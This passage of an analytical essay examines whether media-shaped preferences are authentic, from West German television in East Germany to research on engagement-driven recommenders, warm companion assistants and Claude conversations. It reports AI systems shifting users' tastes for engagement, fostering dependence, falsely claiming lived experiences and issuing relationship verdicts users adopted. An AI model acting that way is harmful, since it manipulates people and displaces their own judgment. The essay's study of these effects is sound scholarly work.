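If viewers learned facts about products from West German television, a woman in Leipzig already knew in 1990 which kinds she wanted to try, while a woman in Dresden had to find out in the shops. The Leipzig woman's preference would then be derived from older ones, such as a wish for clean clothes, and it would be easy to call it her own. But the most heavily advertised goods were food, soap and cleaning products. People in Dresden already knew these kinds of goods, and it is hard to believe that they needed more than three years to learn about the new brands.

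Some of what viewers learned was also doubtful. *The effect of Western TV on crime* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2017) cites an analysis of 67 Western television series, which found that more than half of the characters lived in a dream world of luxury. *Dallas*, the American series about a rich oil family, was particularly popular in East Germany. The paper also cites a study by Hennighausen, which found that Western television made East Germans more likely to think success depends on effort rather than luck. *Dallas* was not presented as fact, so viewers were not told anything false, but they could still have formed a false picture of Western life. A want based on such a picture is less clearly their own, and one could test it by telling them how ordinary West Germans lived.

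The evidence on family size fits new tastes better. Western television lowered fertility in East Germany, according to Bönisch and Hyll, as cited by Friehe and colleagues. Bursztyn and Cantoni mention a similar finding by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea about soap operas in Brazil. A couple who have one child instead of two may have come to like the life they saw on screen. But they may also have learned that other people are happy with small families, so even here new tastes are hard to separate from new information.

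A higher standard of comparison would explain why viewers had higher material aspirations, but one would then also expect more spending and less contentment, and the studies found neither. Friehe and colleagues studied recorded crime in three eastern states between 1993 and 2000, and estimate that areas with earlier reception had about 14 percent less theft and 21 percent more fraud. One would also expect more theft, not less, if television had left viewers frustrated by what they lacked. They suggest that viewers had grown used to seeing luxury by the time the Wall fell, whereas people around Dresden encountered it all at once. That would fit a standard that rises sharply on first exposure and then causes less trouble, but their data do not test the idea directly, and it does not obviously explain the fraud.

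### What the fading can settle

The spending gap had disappeared by 1998, but this does not show that the early viewers' preferences wore off. Western channels reached all of eastern Germany from 1990, and people in both areas had since spent eight years watching the same advertisements and buying from similar shops. The gap could have closed because the early viewers changed, because everyone else did, or both.

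Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1993 a household in Leipzig spends 104 marks on soap and a similar household in Dresden spends 100. The gap disappears by 1998 if the Leipzig household's spending falls to 100 or if the Dresden household's rises to 104. Total spending in each area would not show which preference had changed, since prices and incomes were changing everywhere and the survey did not follow the same households from one wave to the next.

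The fading of the gap between viewers and non-viewers best supports the reading that viewers had learned facts, because non-viewers could later learn them too. The gap could close this way even though learning is usually hard to undo, since viewers in Leipzig did not have to forget anything. The fading also counts against the idea that growing up with advertisements fixes a person's shopping habits for life.

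The evidence does not rule out acquired tastes, because a few years of the same advertisements may have given people in Dresden the same tastes. It also does not rule out a higher standard of comparison, since everyone in eastern Germany could compare themselves with West Germans after 1990. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to cut some viewers off from Western television and shops and see what they still wanted, just as closing the town's gate would help to show why the villager wants to move.

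Some effects of early exposure lasted. In *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017) studied elections in 426 cities and municipalities in Saxony, the state that includes Dresden. They found that places with earlier reception gave fewer votes to parties on the extreme left and extreme right. Those on the left included the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party.

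| Effect of earlier reception | Early 1990s | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per daily minute of advertising | 1.5% higher (1993) | No clear difference in the main results |
| Vote for far-left parties | Lower (1990 and 1994) | No clear difference |
| Vote for far-right parties | About 0.2 percentage points lower (1990) | About 0.4 percentage points lower |

The far-right figures are small in absolute terms, but these parties won only 2.6 percent of the vote on average. Friehe and colleagues think that years of free media had given viewers a more favourable attitude to democracy. They also point to surveys from 1990 in which young people in the areas without reception were less willing to invite a foreigner home. If television caused the difference, the effect of decades of separate programmes lasted through eight years of shared ones. Someone who avoids foreigners may never find out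 that he was wrong about them, whereas people quickly find out whether they like a new soap. However, the places without reception were nearly all in one part of one state, so the lasting gap may have had a local cause unrelated to television.

It therefore matters what the villager's new preference is about. If neighbours who have never visited the town come to like its heating within a few years of moving there, her visits probably just let her find out sooner that she likes it. Her liking could still be inauthentic, since a whole population can pick up the same taste from the same advertisements. If she has also come to think less of people who stay in the village, that attitude may last much longer, and she has more reason to ask where it came from.

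### Advertisements meant for someone else

The companies that advertised on ARD were trying to sell to West Germans. They had little reason to care what viewers in Leipzig wanted, since those viewers could not buy the products. This helps the research, because no advertiser chose East Germans for being easy to persuade. It also makes it harder to say that the advertisers interfered with East Germans, who had gone out of their way to watch.

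An advertisement designed to create a want may do so in anyone who sees it. If a jingle bypasses people's judgment in Hamburg, it can do the same in Leipzig. The resulting want is no more authentic in Leipzig just because the company was advertising to West Germans.

Hyll and Schneider note that West Germany deliberately sought East German viewers, putting up masts near the border to extend its reach and making some programmes especially for them. But a viewer in Leipzig still saw the same schedule as her neighbours, and no broadcaster chose her next programme based on what had held her attention the night before.

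## Recommender systems that shift what users want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each person sees, based on what held their attention before. Companies usually design it to maximise engagement, measured by things like clicks, likes and watch time. Its training can favour sequences of videos that change people's tastes, even if nobody at the company wants that.

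### Clicks tonight and clicks over a month

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mira likes slow films about mountaineering. Her video service has few of them, so she clicks on 4 of the 10 videos it recommends each evening. If she came to like short comedy clips, which the service has plenty of, she would click on 9 of the 10. Recommending only clips for three evenings would change her taste, but she would click on only 2 of the 10 on each of those evenings.

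A system that only predicts the next click will recommend the films, because they get 4 clicks and the clips get 2, and it will do the same the following evening. A system trained to maximise clicks over 30 evenings will do better with the clips, which bring in 3 × 2 + 27 × 9 = 249 clicks, while the films bring in 30 × 4 = 120. Companies can train for long-run totals with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. Sequences of recommendations that happen to change the tastes of people like Mira get more clicks, so training makes those sequences more common, even if the program has no concept of taste and no intention to change anyone's.

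Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe an incentive for recommender systems to shift users' preferences so that users are easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them, others because people who have them feel strongly and so engage more.

Predicting only the next click avoids some of this influence but allows other kinds. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline may trust the service less. A system that predicts only the next click will still recommend the headline, whereas one trained to optimize over a longer period can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

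It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how long a person would watch over the whole session. Each recommendation was a separate decision, but the predicted watch time depended on what the service would recommend next. Under simplified conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations produces the same behaviour as reinforcement learning. Real services depart from these conditions because their users change and companies filter and reorder the recommendations.

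It is less clear whether Mira's taste for clips would be her own. She would probably still laugh at them if she learned how she came to like them, so the taste would not depend on concealment in Colburn's sense. On Mele's test, it matters whether she could shed the taste and whether her other values support it. She might find the influence harder to notice than a viewer in Leipzig did, because her neighbours don't see the same schedule.

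### Forecasting how a feed will change people

Carroll and colleagues propose in the 2022 paper that companies should estimate how a recommender will change its users before deploying it. They tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check an estimate.

In the simulation, a preference is an angle on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. At each step, a user sees a selection of items and picks one, usually one that suits her. She then shifts her preferences towards ones that will be convenient given what she expects to see, while also giving some weight to her present preferences. This is much like forming an adaptive preference, except that in the model she chooses the change. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

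The forecasting method uses only what users saw and what they chose, which a real company could record. Carroll and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from her history, and a fixed formula turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers used it to pick the next selection, simulated the user's choice, added both to her history and repeated the process. The estimates were almost as good as those of a method given the true model of how preferences changed.

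They also needed a standard for judging the changes. One option was the users' initial preferences, but people's preferences change anyway. The other was what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a person would go through if she could see and take in all the available content. Since nobody can do that, they used the changes users go through with a recommender that picks items at random.

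They then penalised systems for moving users away from these standards. A penalised system's reward gave equal weight to engagement according to the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated histories.

| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural shifts | Total |
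|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-run system without a penalty got the most engagement. It also shifted users' preferences so far that the items they chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The system that optimized only for the next choice shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-run system kept users much closer to both standards.

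The long-run system lost about 30 percent of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but few companies would. The high total shows that training can reduce these shifts, but it doesn't show that users were better off, because the penalised systems were trained to raise that total.

A real company would have to train and evaluate its system on estimated preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised long-run system still had a much higher true total than the one without a penalty, 15.5 against 3.4. The estimates put the unpenalised system's total at 7.2, so a company that relied on them would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

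They also designed the simulation so that a long-run system would benefit from shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The results therefore show that a feed can shift preferences in this way, but not that existing feeds do. If such forecasts work on real users, however, a company will find it harder to claim as an excuse that it never meant to change anyone. It would be more like the Brazilian officials who could foresee that contact would leave people dependent and did nothing to prevent it.

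### What a baseline condemns and what it excuses

Suppose a feed introduces one user to chess and another to online gambling. Each now values the videos she watches at 9, but would have valued them at 2 after a year of random recommendations. The gap is 7 in both cases, so penalising such gaps discourages the system equally from creating a chess player and a gambler. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because they want to flag any change they have no specific reason to trust. That is reasonable if somebody reviews the flagged changes. An automatic penalty does more harm, because the system will learn to keep people away from new interests they would have been glad to discover.

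Random recommendations also influence people. In the simulation, they moved users towards the region opposite the one the unpenalised systems favoured. Calling one of these movements natural doesn't make it better. Other researchers have compared recommender feeds with chronological feeds, other recommenders, or no platform at all, and each comparison answers a different question.

A baseline test can also miss harm. If a man would have become addicted to gambling anyway, a feed that leaves his addiction untouched has not moved him from his baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a system with no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Similarly, a feed that preserved the wish of Enoch's hungry woman to go without food would pass the test, although injustice had shaped that wish.

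### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues (2024) start from a standard model of decisions, in which a system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed rule assigns a reward. In their version, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then have a different reward for each state of mind the person might be in.

The earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how this works. His ratings are as follows.

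| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob the theories turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his present state. Suppose the system acts three times and Bob rates each action by the preferences he has just before it. Showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone every time scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With only two actions, the scores are 0 and 20, so converting him scores higher only if enough actions follow to make up for the initial −100.

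Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If she would give higher average ratings after the change than the system could ever get from her before it, changing her is the system's best policy over a long enough period.

One of the eight notions of alignment they compare is to rate each action by the person's preferences at the time. The table groups the eight by whose preferences count.

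| Whose preferences count | Notion | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Real-time reward | Converts him | Gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at each moment, one step ahead | Myopic reward | Leaves him alone, but keeps a believer believing | Ignores later costs |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of his preferences unchanged | Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Often allows little else |
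| The person at the end | Final reward | Converts him | Gains by winning people over by any means |
| The person at the start | Initial reward | Leaves him alone, but keeps a believer believing | Can lock people into old preferences |
| The person as he would have become without the system | Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| One chosen version of the person | Privileged reward | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
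| Every version he could become | ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

A system judged by a person's initial preferences can still change the person in bad ways, even though it gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. By the standard of his initial ambition, an AI assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. The natural shifts notion in effect averages a person's selves using weights set by the baseline. It gives the same bad result, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

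Real-time reward can give influence a higher score even when the person rejects it both before and after it happens. Suppose she now rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and after being influenced would rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. She prefers to be left alone in both cases. Yet over three steps, influencing her twice and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while never influencing her scores 15. The total is higher because she gives higher ratings once she has changed. A company could make the same mistake if it compared satisfaction scores from before and after a shift in users' idea of a good score.

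ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then looks for an allowed policy that no other allowed policy improves on. This extends Pettigrew's condition that a person should approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD sometimes permits influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck would be worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. Bob's present self, however, rates any exposure to the theories as worse than none, so the system can only leave him alone.

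The failures that Carroll and colleagues found in all eight notions seem hard to avoid. If changed preferences count, a system can gain by creating them, but if they don't, it may hold people back from changes that would be good for them. The examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would in practice. A notion that is too cautious for a tutor may suit a shopping site. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

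The model also has no explicit way for Bob to rate how his preferences change, which matters for authenticity. He might not mind becoming a believer because he had seen good evidence, but object strongly if a feed had made him one because believers watch more. In the paper's example of a more welcome influence with the same ratings, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include preferences about changes in preferences. That would help, though manipulation could change those preferences too.

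### Limits on the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes limits on how much. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under a baseline. The proposal requires that

- the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period is no more than a budget *B*
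- Δ(*t*) is never more than a maximum *δ*.

The budget is meant to limit the total change, and the maximum is meant to limit its speed. The baseline can vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention for a feed or a human tutor for teaching software.

A limit on total change would help against a manipulator who works in small steps, like Beth's dean. A limit on the speed of change would give Beth time to notice what was happening and object.

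However, the formulas don't quite do this. Suppose *B* is 20, *δ* is 3, and a feed gives someone a taste for jazz that puts her 1 point from her baseline. If she keeps the taste, she adds 1 to the total every week and uses up the budget in 20 weeks, although her tastes haven't changed since the first week. The system would then have to bring her back to her baseline. A feed could also move her 3 points in a single week without breaking the speed limit, because *δ* limits how far she is from the baseline, not how fast she gets there. Limiting speed would require comparing each week's gap with the previous week's.

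Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss a feed that is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes. The average of the two outcomes could match the person's original preferences even though neither outcome is close to them. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch, and these problems look fixable.

Even good limits on the size and speed of preference changes would be only a rough guide to whether a preference is someone's own. The villager may change her mind about the town in one afternoon, when she learns that it can cure her lungs. That change is large and fast, but it follows from what she already wanted. If she slowly came to find her house uncomfortable, the change might stay within both limits even though she had never thought about it. The limits make most sense for systems with so many users that nobody can examine each change.

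Kanwal and Tran add other conditions. One is that a system should not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences. This would help to distinguish news of a real cure from a conspiracy theory. Another is that people should not reject what happened when they look back on it, though this condition has the usual weakness of relying on later endorsement.

### Evidence from real feeds

Large experiments on real feeds have mostly measured political opinions, feelings and time spent, not what people want from their feeds or their lives.

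*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on their computers for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' usual ranking. The rest saw changes such as more posts that a language model judged interesting to both Republicans and Democrats, or added news from credible sources.

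Across the five alternatives, a measure of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This change is small, but comparable to the gap's average growth over two and a half years in recent decades. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or empathy for the other side.

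The effects might have been larger if the extension had also worked on phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out had made the groups differ.

Feelings about a party can affect how someone votes, but they are not a ranking of options. Time spent on X is even harder to interpret. A person may stay longer because she likes it more, or because it takes her longer to find the posts she came for. The final survey took place while the feeds were still altered, so it could not show whether the change in feelings would last.

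Earlier experiments mostly found no effect on polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023. One showed people less from politically like-minded sources and the other showed them fewer reshared posts, but neither made their opinions less polarised. Stray and colleagues report that putting posts in chronological order had no effect on polarisation either. They also cite an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, in which ranking polarising posts lower for ten days reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 points.

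The choice of baseline may explain some of the disagreement. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. The participants became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing, but also read less news. A platform's effect on polarisation could therefore be small compared with a chronological version of the same platform, but noticeable compared with no platform. But the experiments involved different people in different years, so they don't establish this.

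*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) comes closer to measuring preferences. In this field experiment during the 2024 US elections, researchers used paid quizzes to encourage young adults to follow particular video creators, whom an algorithm matched to each person's interests. Following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy attitudes to the left and increased their political engagement. Policy attitudes often involve preferring one option to another, so this is evidence that sustained exposure can change some preferences. But the experiment tested the effect of following creators, not of how a feed ranks posts, and people may watch more closely when they expect a quiz.

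None of these experiments compared a system trained for long-run engagement with one that only predicts the next click. To test whether the long-run system changes what people want, researchers could randomly assign users to one of the two for six months and then offer everyone the same wide choice of videos. If the groups chose differently, researchers could give both the same feed for a few months and repeat the offer to see whether the difference lasted. They could also tell people how their original feed had selected videos and ask whether they wanted it back.

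## Conversational assistants that change what users want or value

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its replies for one person and can respond to her objections as she raises them, whereas a feed can only choose among things other people have made. The assistant can also draw on more facts than she can and never gets tired, so its users are already using something more capable than themselves in some respects. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions.

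Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, and 33 percent said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The researchers then ran an experiment to find out how regular use affects what people want.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

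Participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made the versions by adding a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity at different strengths. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed an interest in the relationship. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half British politics.

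In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell about 3 points and ratings of the cold ones rose nearly 4.

Attachment grew over the same month. Each week participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. People with warm versions were about 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness rose faster. At the end they rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the model once, and its warmth made no clear difference to their intentions a month later. This suggests repeated use matters, though Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random.

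Research on addiction distinguishes liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but not always. The table groups participants by changes over the month in their liking for the model and in their sadness at stopping, which the researchers used to measure wanting.

| | Liked it more | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|
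| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanted it less | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat wanting an assistant more while liking it less as a sign of dependence. They would expect one extra person to show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version of the assistant rather than a cold one. Their odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25 percent with a warm version and 21 percent with a cold one, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one. The difference was larger, at one extra person in 11, between people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

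The sorting uses only the direction of each change, so a participant whose liking fell slightly counts the same as one who came to find the model tedious. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some may have wanted the model more because it was going away, which would make their preference counteradaptive, and others may just have been sad that something was ending. The question about future companionship largely avoids this problem, because other AI models would still be available after the study.

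Wanting and liking can also rise together, as they did for nearly half of these participants. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that attachment to AI grew by 33 percentage points more in one group of users than in a comparison group, and satisfaction by 11 points more.

### Whether such a want is one's own

Suppose Nadia talks to a warm assistant every evening. In the first week she looks forward to the conversations because they are fun. A month later she finds them rather dull, but misses them more than ever when she is away. Her desire to talk to the assistant began as a derived preference, based on her wish to enjoy herself. It has grown stronger as that reason has weakened, so something else must be sustaining it.

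Most accounts of autonomy would give some reason to doubt that Nadia's want for the assistant is her own. On Mele's account, a want that grows while her opinion of the assistant falls probably did not come from her own judgment, though it would also matter whether she could shed it. On Christman's later view, she might well feel alienated from the want once she understood how a month of daily chats had produced it. On Frankfurt's account, the answer depends on how she feels about the want. If she wishes she could stop wanting the assistant, she resembles his unwilling addict, but if she is wholeheartedly glad to want it, the want is hers.

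People often have good reasons to want what they don't enjoy, so a gap between wanting and liking is not decisive. A man may visit a dying friend more often as the visits become more painful. So it matters whether Nadia has a reason other than enjoyment to keep talking to the assistant. Kirk and colleagues measured several possible reasons. Participants found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and a month with a warm version had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Their feeling that the model understood them declined in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. Nadia's case is therefore unlike a long friendship in which the novelty wears off but the friends come to know each other better. These results are averages, however, and a particular user may have a reason that the scales missed.

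The warm versions were still slightly more engaging than the cold ones at the end of the month, so someone who then preferred a warm assistant was choosing the one she was likely to enjoy more. The evidence therefore casts more doubt on a growing desire for AI company in general than on a preference for a warm assistant over a cold one.

A month with a warm version also changed what people thought AI was. They placed the model about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and their belief that AI systems are really conscious was about 5 points higher. Nadia might keep talking to her assistant because she now thinks it would be hurt if she stopped. In that case her want depends on a belief she got partly from false statements in the model's output about experiences it had lived through, so it did not come from exposure alone.

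Attachment may also make it harder for people to tell which wants are their own. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes Liu and colleagues' survey of AI companion users. Frequent users were more attached, and more attached users reported greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of who they were. If attachment causes this loss of clarity, Nadia will find it harder to say whether a want fits the rest of her attitudes. But participants took the survey only once, so people with a less clear sense of who they are may instead become more attached.

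### Asking an assistant what is right

An assistant might make a person want its company, but it might also change the values by which she judges everything else. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a value judgement inauthentic if it does not match the person's own values, meaning her lasting principles rather than her passing preferences. In their example, someone is considering a development that would clear a forest. She has the facts right, but under pressure she does not notice while talking to an assistant, she comes to believe that economic needs should override protecting the environment.

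A conversation seldom reveals a person's lasting principles, so the researchers rated the potential for an inauthentic judgement, which depends on how far the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. A rating of "moderate" means the user regularly lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, and "severe" means she does so systematically, for example by saying she trusts only its ethical guidance. According to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, about 1 conversation in 210 was moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones.

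In many of these conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave a firm verdict, calling the partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave, and some users seem to have ended relationships as a result. Users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely argued with it. Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgment voluntarily rather than being passively manipulated.

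That makes it harder to accuse Claude of interference, but it doesn't make the resulting judgement the user's own, since Westlund's deferential wife also defers voluntarily. Suppose a user leaves her boyfriend and a friend asks why. If she can say only that Claude called him manipulative, she has not yet made the judgement her own. She may have done so if she can describe what he did and why it matters to her, even if Claude used the word first. People have long taken such questions to friends and priests, so a high rating for potential is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

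Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who had actually made an inauthentic value judgement, and found none in the 1.5 million conversations. But they found signs of inauthentic actions in 0.018 percent of the conversations. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

Finding no inauthentic value judgements is weak evidence that there were none. The researchers relied on signs such as regret in the same conversation, so they could detect a change in values only if the user had partly rejected it. A user who had fully adopted the assistant's priorities would feel no regret, just as Beth was happy with the values that her dean gave her.

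Users' ratings have a similar weakness. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average where the rating model classified a user as having actually made an inauthentic value judgement. This is to be expected, because regret was often part of the evidence for that classification. The researchers also found no confirmed examples on which to test this part of their method. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged still rated those conversations above average.

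Companies use people's ratings to train assistants, so training might reward replies that take over the user's judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each prompt, then used a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies are better, to pick the best one. Picking replies this way did not change the share that took over the user's judgment by much.

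### A company studying its own product

Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models did almost all of the rating. A small model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. A rating model that tends to call people's partners toxic might fail to flag another Claude model for doing the same.

The researchers checked the larger model's ratings of 50 conversations against one person's. The ratings matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, and a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases.

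The check was also too small to show how accurate the rates for rare cases are. If the model wrongly rated just 1 harmless conversation in 4,200 as severe, those mistakes would account for half of the reported severe cases. In a test, the small model also made the opposite error, discarding about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rates are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude.

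Anthropic has an interest in reporting low rates, but it also published evidence that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The researchers could not tell why, though one possible reason is a change in the kind of user who leaves ratings. They released the instructions they gave the models that assessed the conversations, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants. Outsiders still cannot read the conversations to check Anthropic's figures.

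The method is also limited because it treats each conversation in isolation, which independent raters would not fix. To find out whether an assistant changes people's values, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and know how much people's moral judgements shift without the assistant.

### Changed minds and unsteady ones

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured such shifts without having participants talk to an AI model. In several sessions over up to two weeks, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in traits such as the years of life they stood to gain from a transplant and their number of dependent children. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated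 pair changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often for harder pairs.

If 15 out of 100 users change their answer to a hard moral question after using an assistant for a month, the assistant may not be the cause. Researchers would need a comparison group and the direction of each change. Suppose 12 of the 15 moved towards the assistant's view and 3 moved away from it, while changes in the comparison group went equally in both directions. The assistant would then probably have changed some minds, but it could have done so with good arguments or with flattery.

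Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show whether a change was considered or arbitrary. Many of their participants came to rely more on whichever feature they thought most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Either could make their answers more consistent. Similarly, if someone asks the villager on five different days whether she wants to move to the town, she may say yes every time because she is thinking only about her lungs.

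Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well. This would help, but Moll's hypnotised man had reasons for bowing to a flowerpot, and someone who has talked a question through with an assistant can repeat what it wrote. A better test might be to give her a case she has not discussed with the assistant. If she has adopted a principle, she should be able to apply it and say where it stops applying, but she will have little to go on if she has adopted only a verdict.

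Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values would be less likely to displace them. But a record of someone's values can go out of date. Keswani and colleagues trained simple AI models to predict each participant's choices from her earlier ones. For the least consistent participants, the predictions got worse over time in three tests out of four. An assistant that relied on a record of a user's values might keep steering her back to ones she had good reason to abandon. To avoid this, it could show her the record from time to time and ask what she would change, preferably before giving its own opinion.

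## A human community beside a superintelligent civilization

The town over the hill could know the villager better than any present-day assistant knows its users, and it can do much more than talk to her. Suppose she used to prefer the village and now wants to move, and consider four versions of the town:

1. She can see it from the hill, but nobody from the village may go in.
2. She may visit and come home whenever she likes, and nobody chooses what she sees.
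3. It sends gifts, first her monthly treatment and later heaters and seed, until the village could not get through a winter without them.
4. It predicts how each thing it might show her would affect her wishes, and shows her whatever is most likely to make her want to move.

The table applies five of the tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Visible only | Free visits | Gifts | Chosen displays |
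|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | Hers | Hers | Hers if she knows how far she depends on them | Not hers if it works only while hidden |
| Structural | Hers | Hers | Hers unless she resents wanting it | Hers |
| Historical | Probably hers | Hers | Probably hers | Depends on whether she could still judge |
| Later endorsement | May fail | Likely to pass | Likely to pass | Almost sure to pass |
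| Baseline | Changed, if the baseline leaves out the town | Changed by the visits | Perhaps only her options changed | Changed, unless any tour would have done it |

The structural test again fails to distinguish an honest visit from a manipulated one. The test of later endorsement ranks the versions in nearly the reverse of the expected order. In the first version, the town does least to the villager, but she is most likely to regret having looked, because she wants something she can't have. In the fourth, the town can choose displays that will leave her glad as well as eager, so her gladness is very little evidence that her new preferences are authentic.

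The historical test is hard to apply to the displays. If everything the town shows her is true and she thinks it over carefully, the town hasn't obviously bypassed her judgment. But one-sided evidence could still mislead her, as it could a careful jury that hears only the prosecution. The covert-influence test works better here, because someone can tell her how the town chose the displays and see whether she still wants to move.

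The gifts may not have changed how much she likes village life. She might still stay if the village could make its own heaters and medicine, but the town has made staying worse for her, as the Nambikwara post did with its axes.

By the baseline test, all four versions probably changed her preference compared with a world without the town. The chosen displays may not have changed it compared with an ordinary tour, even though the town tried to steer her.

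### Living in sight of better minds

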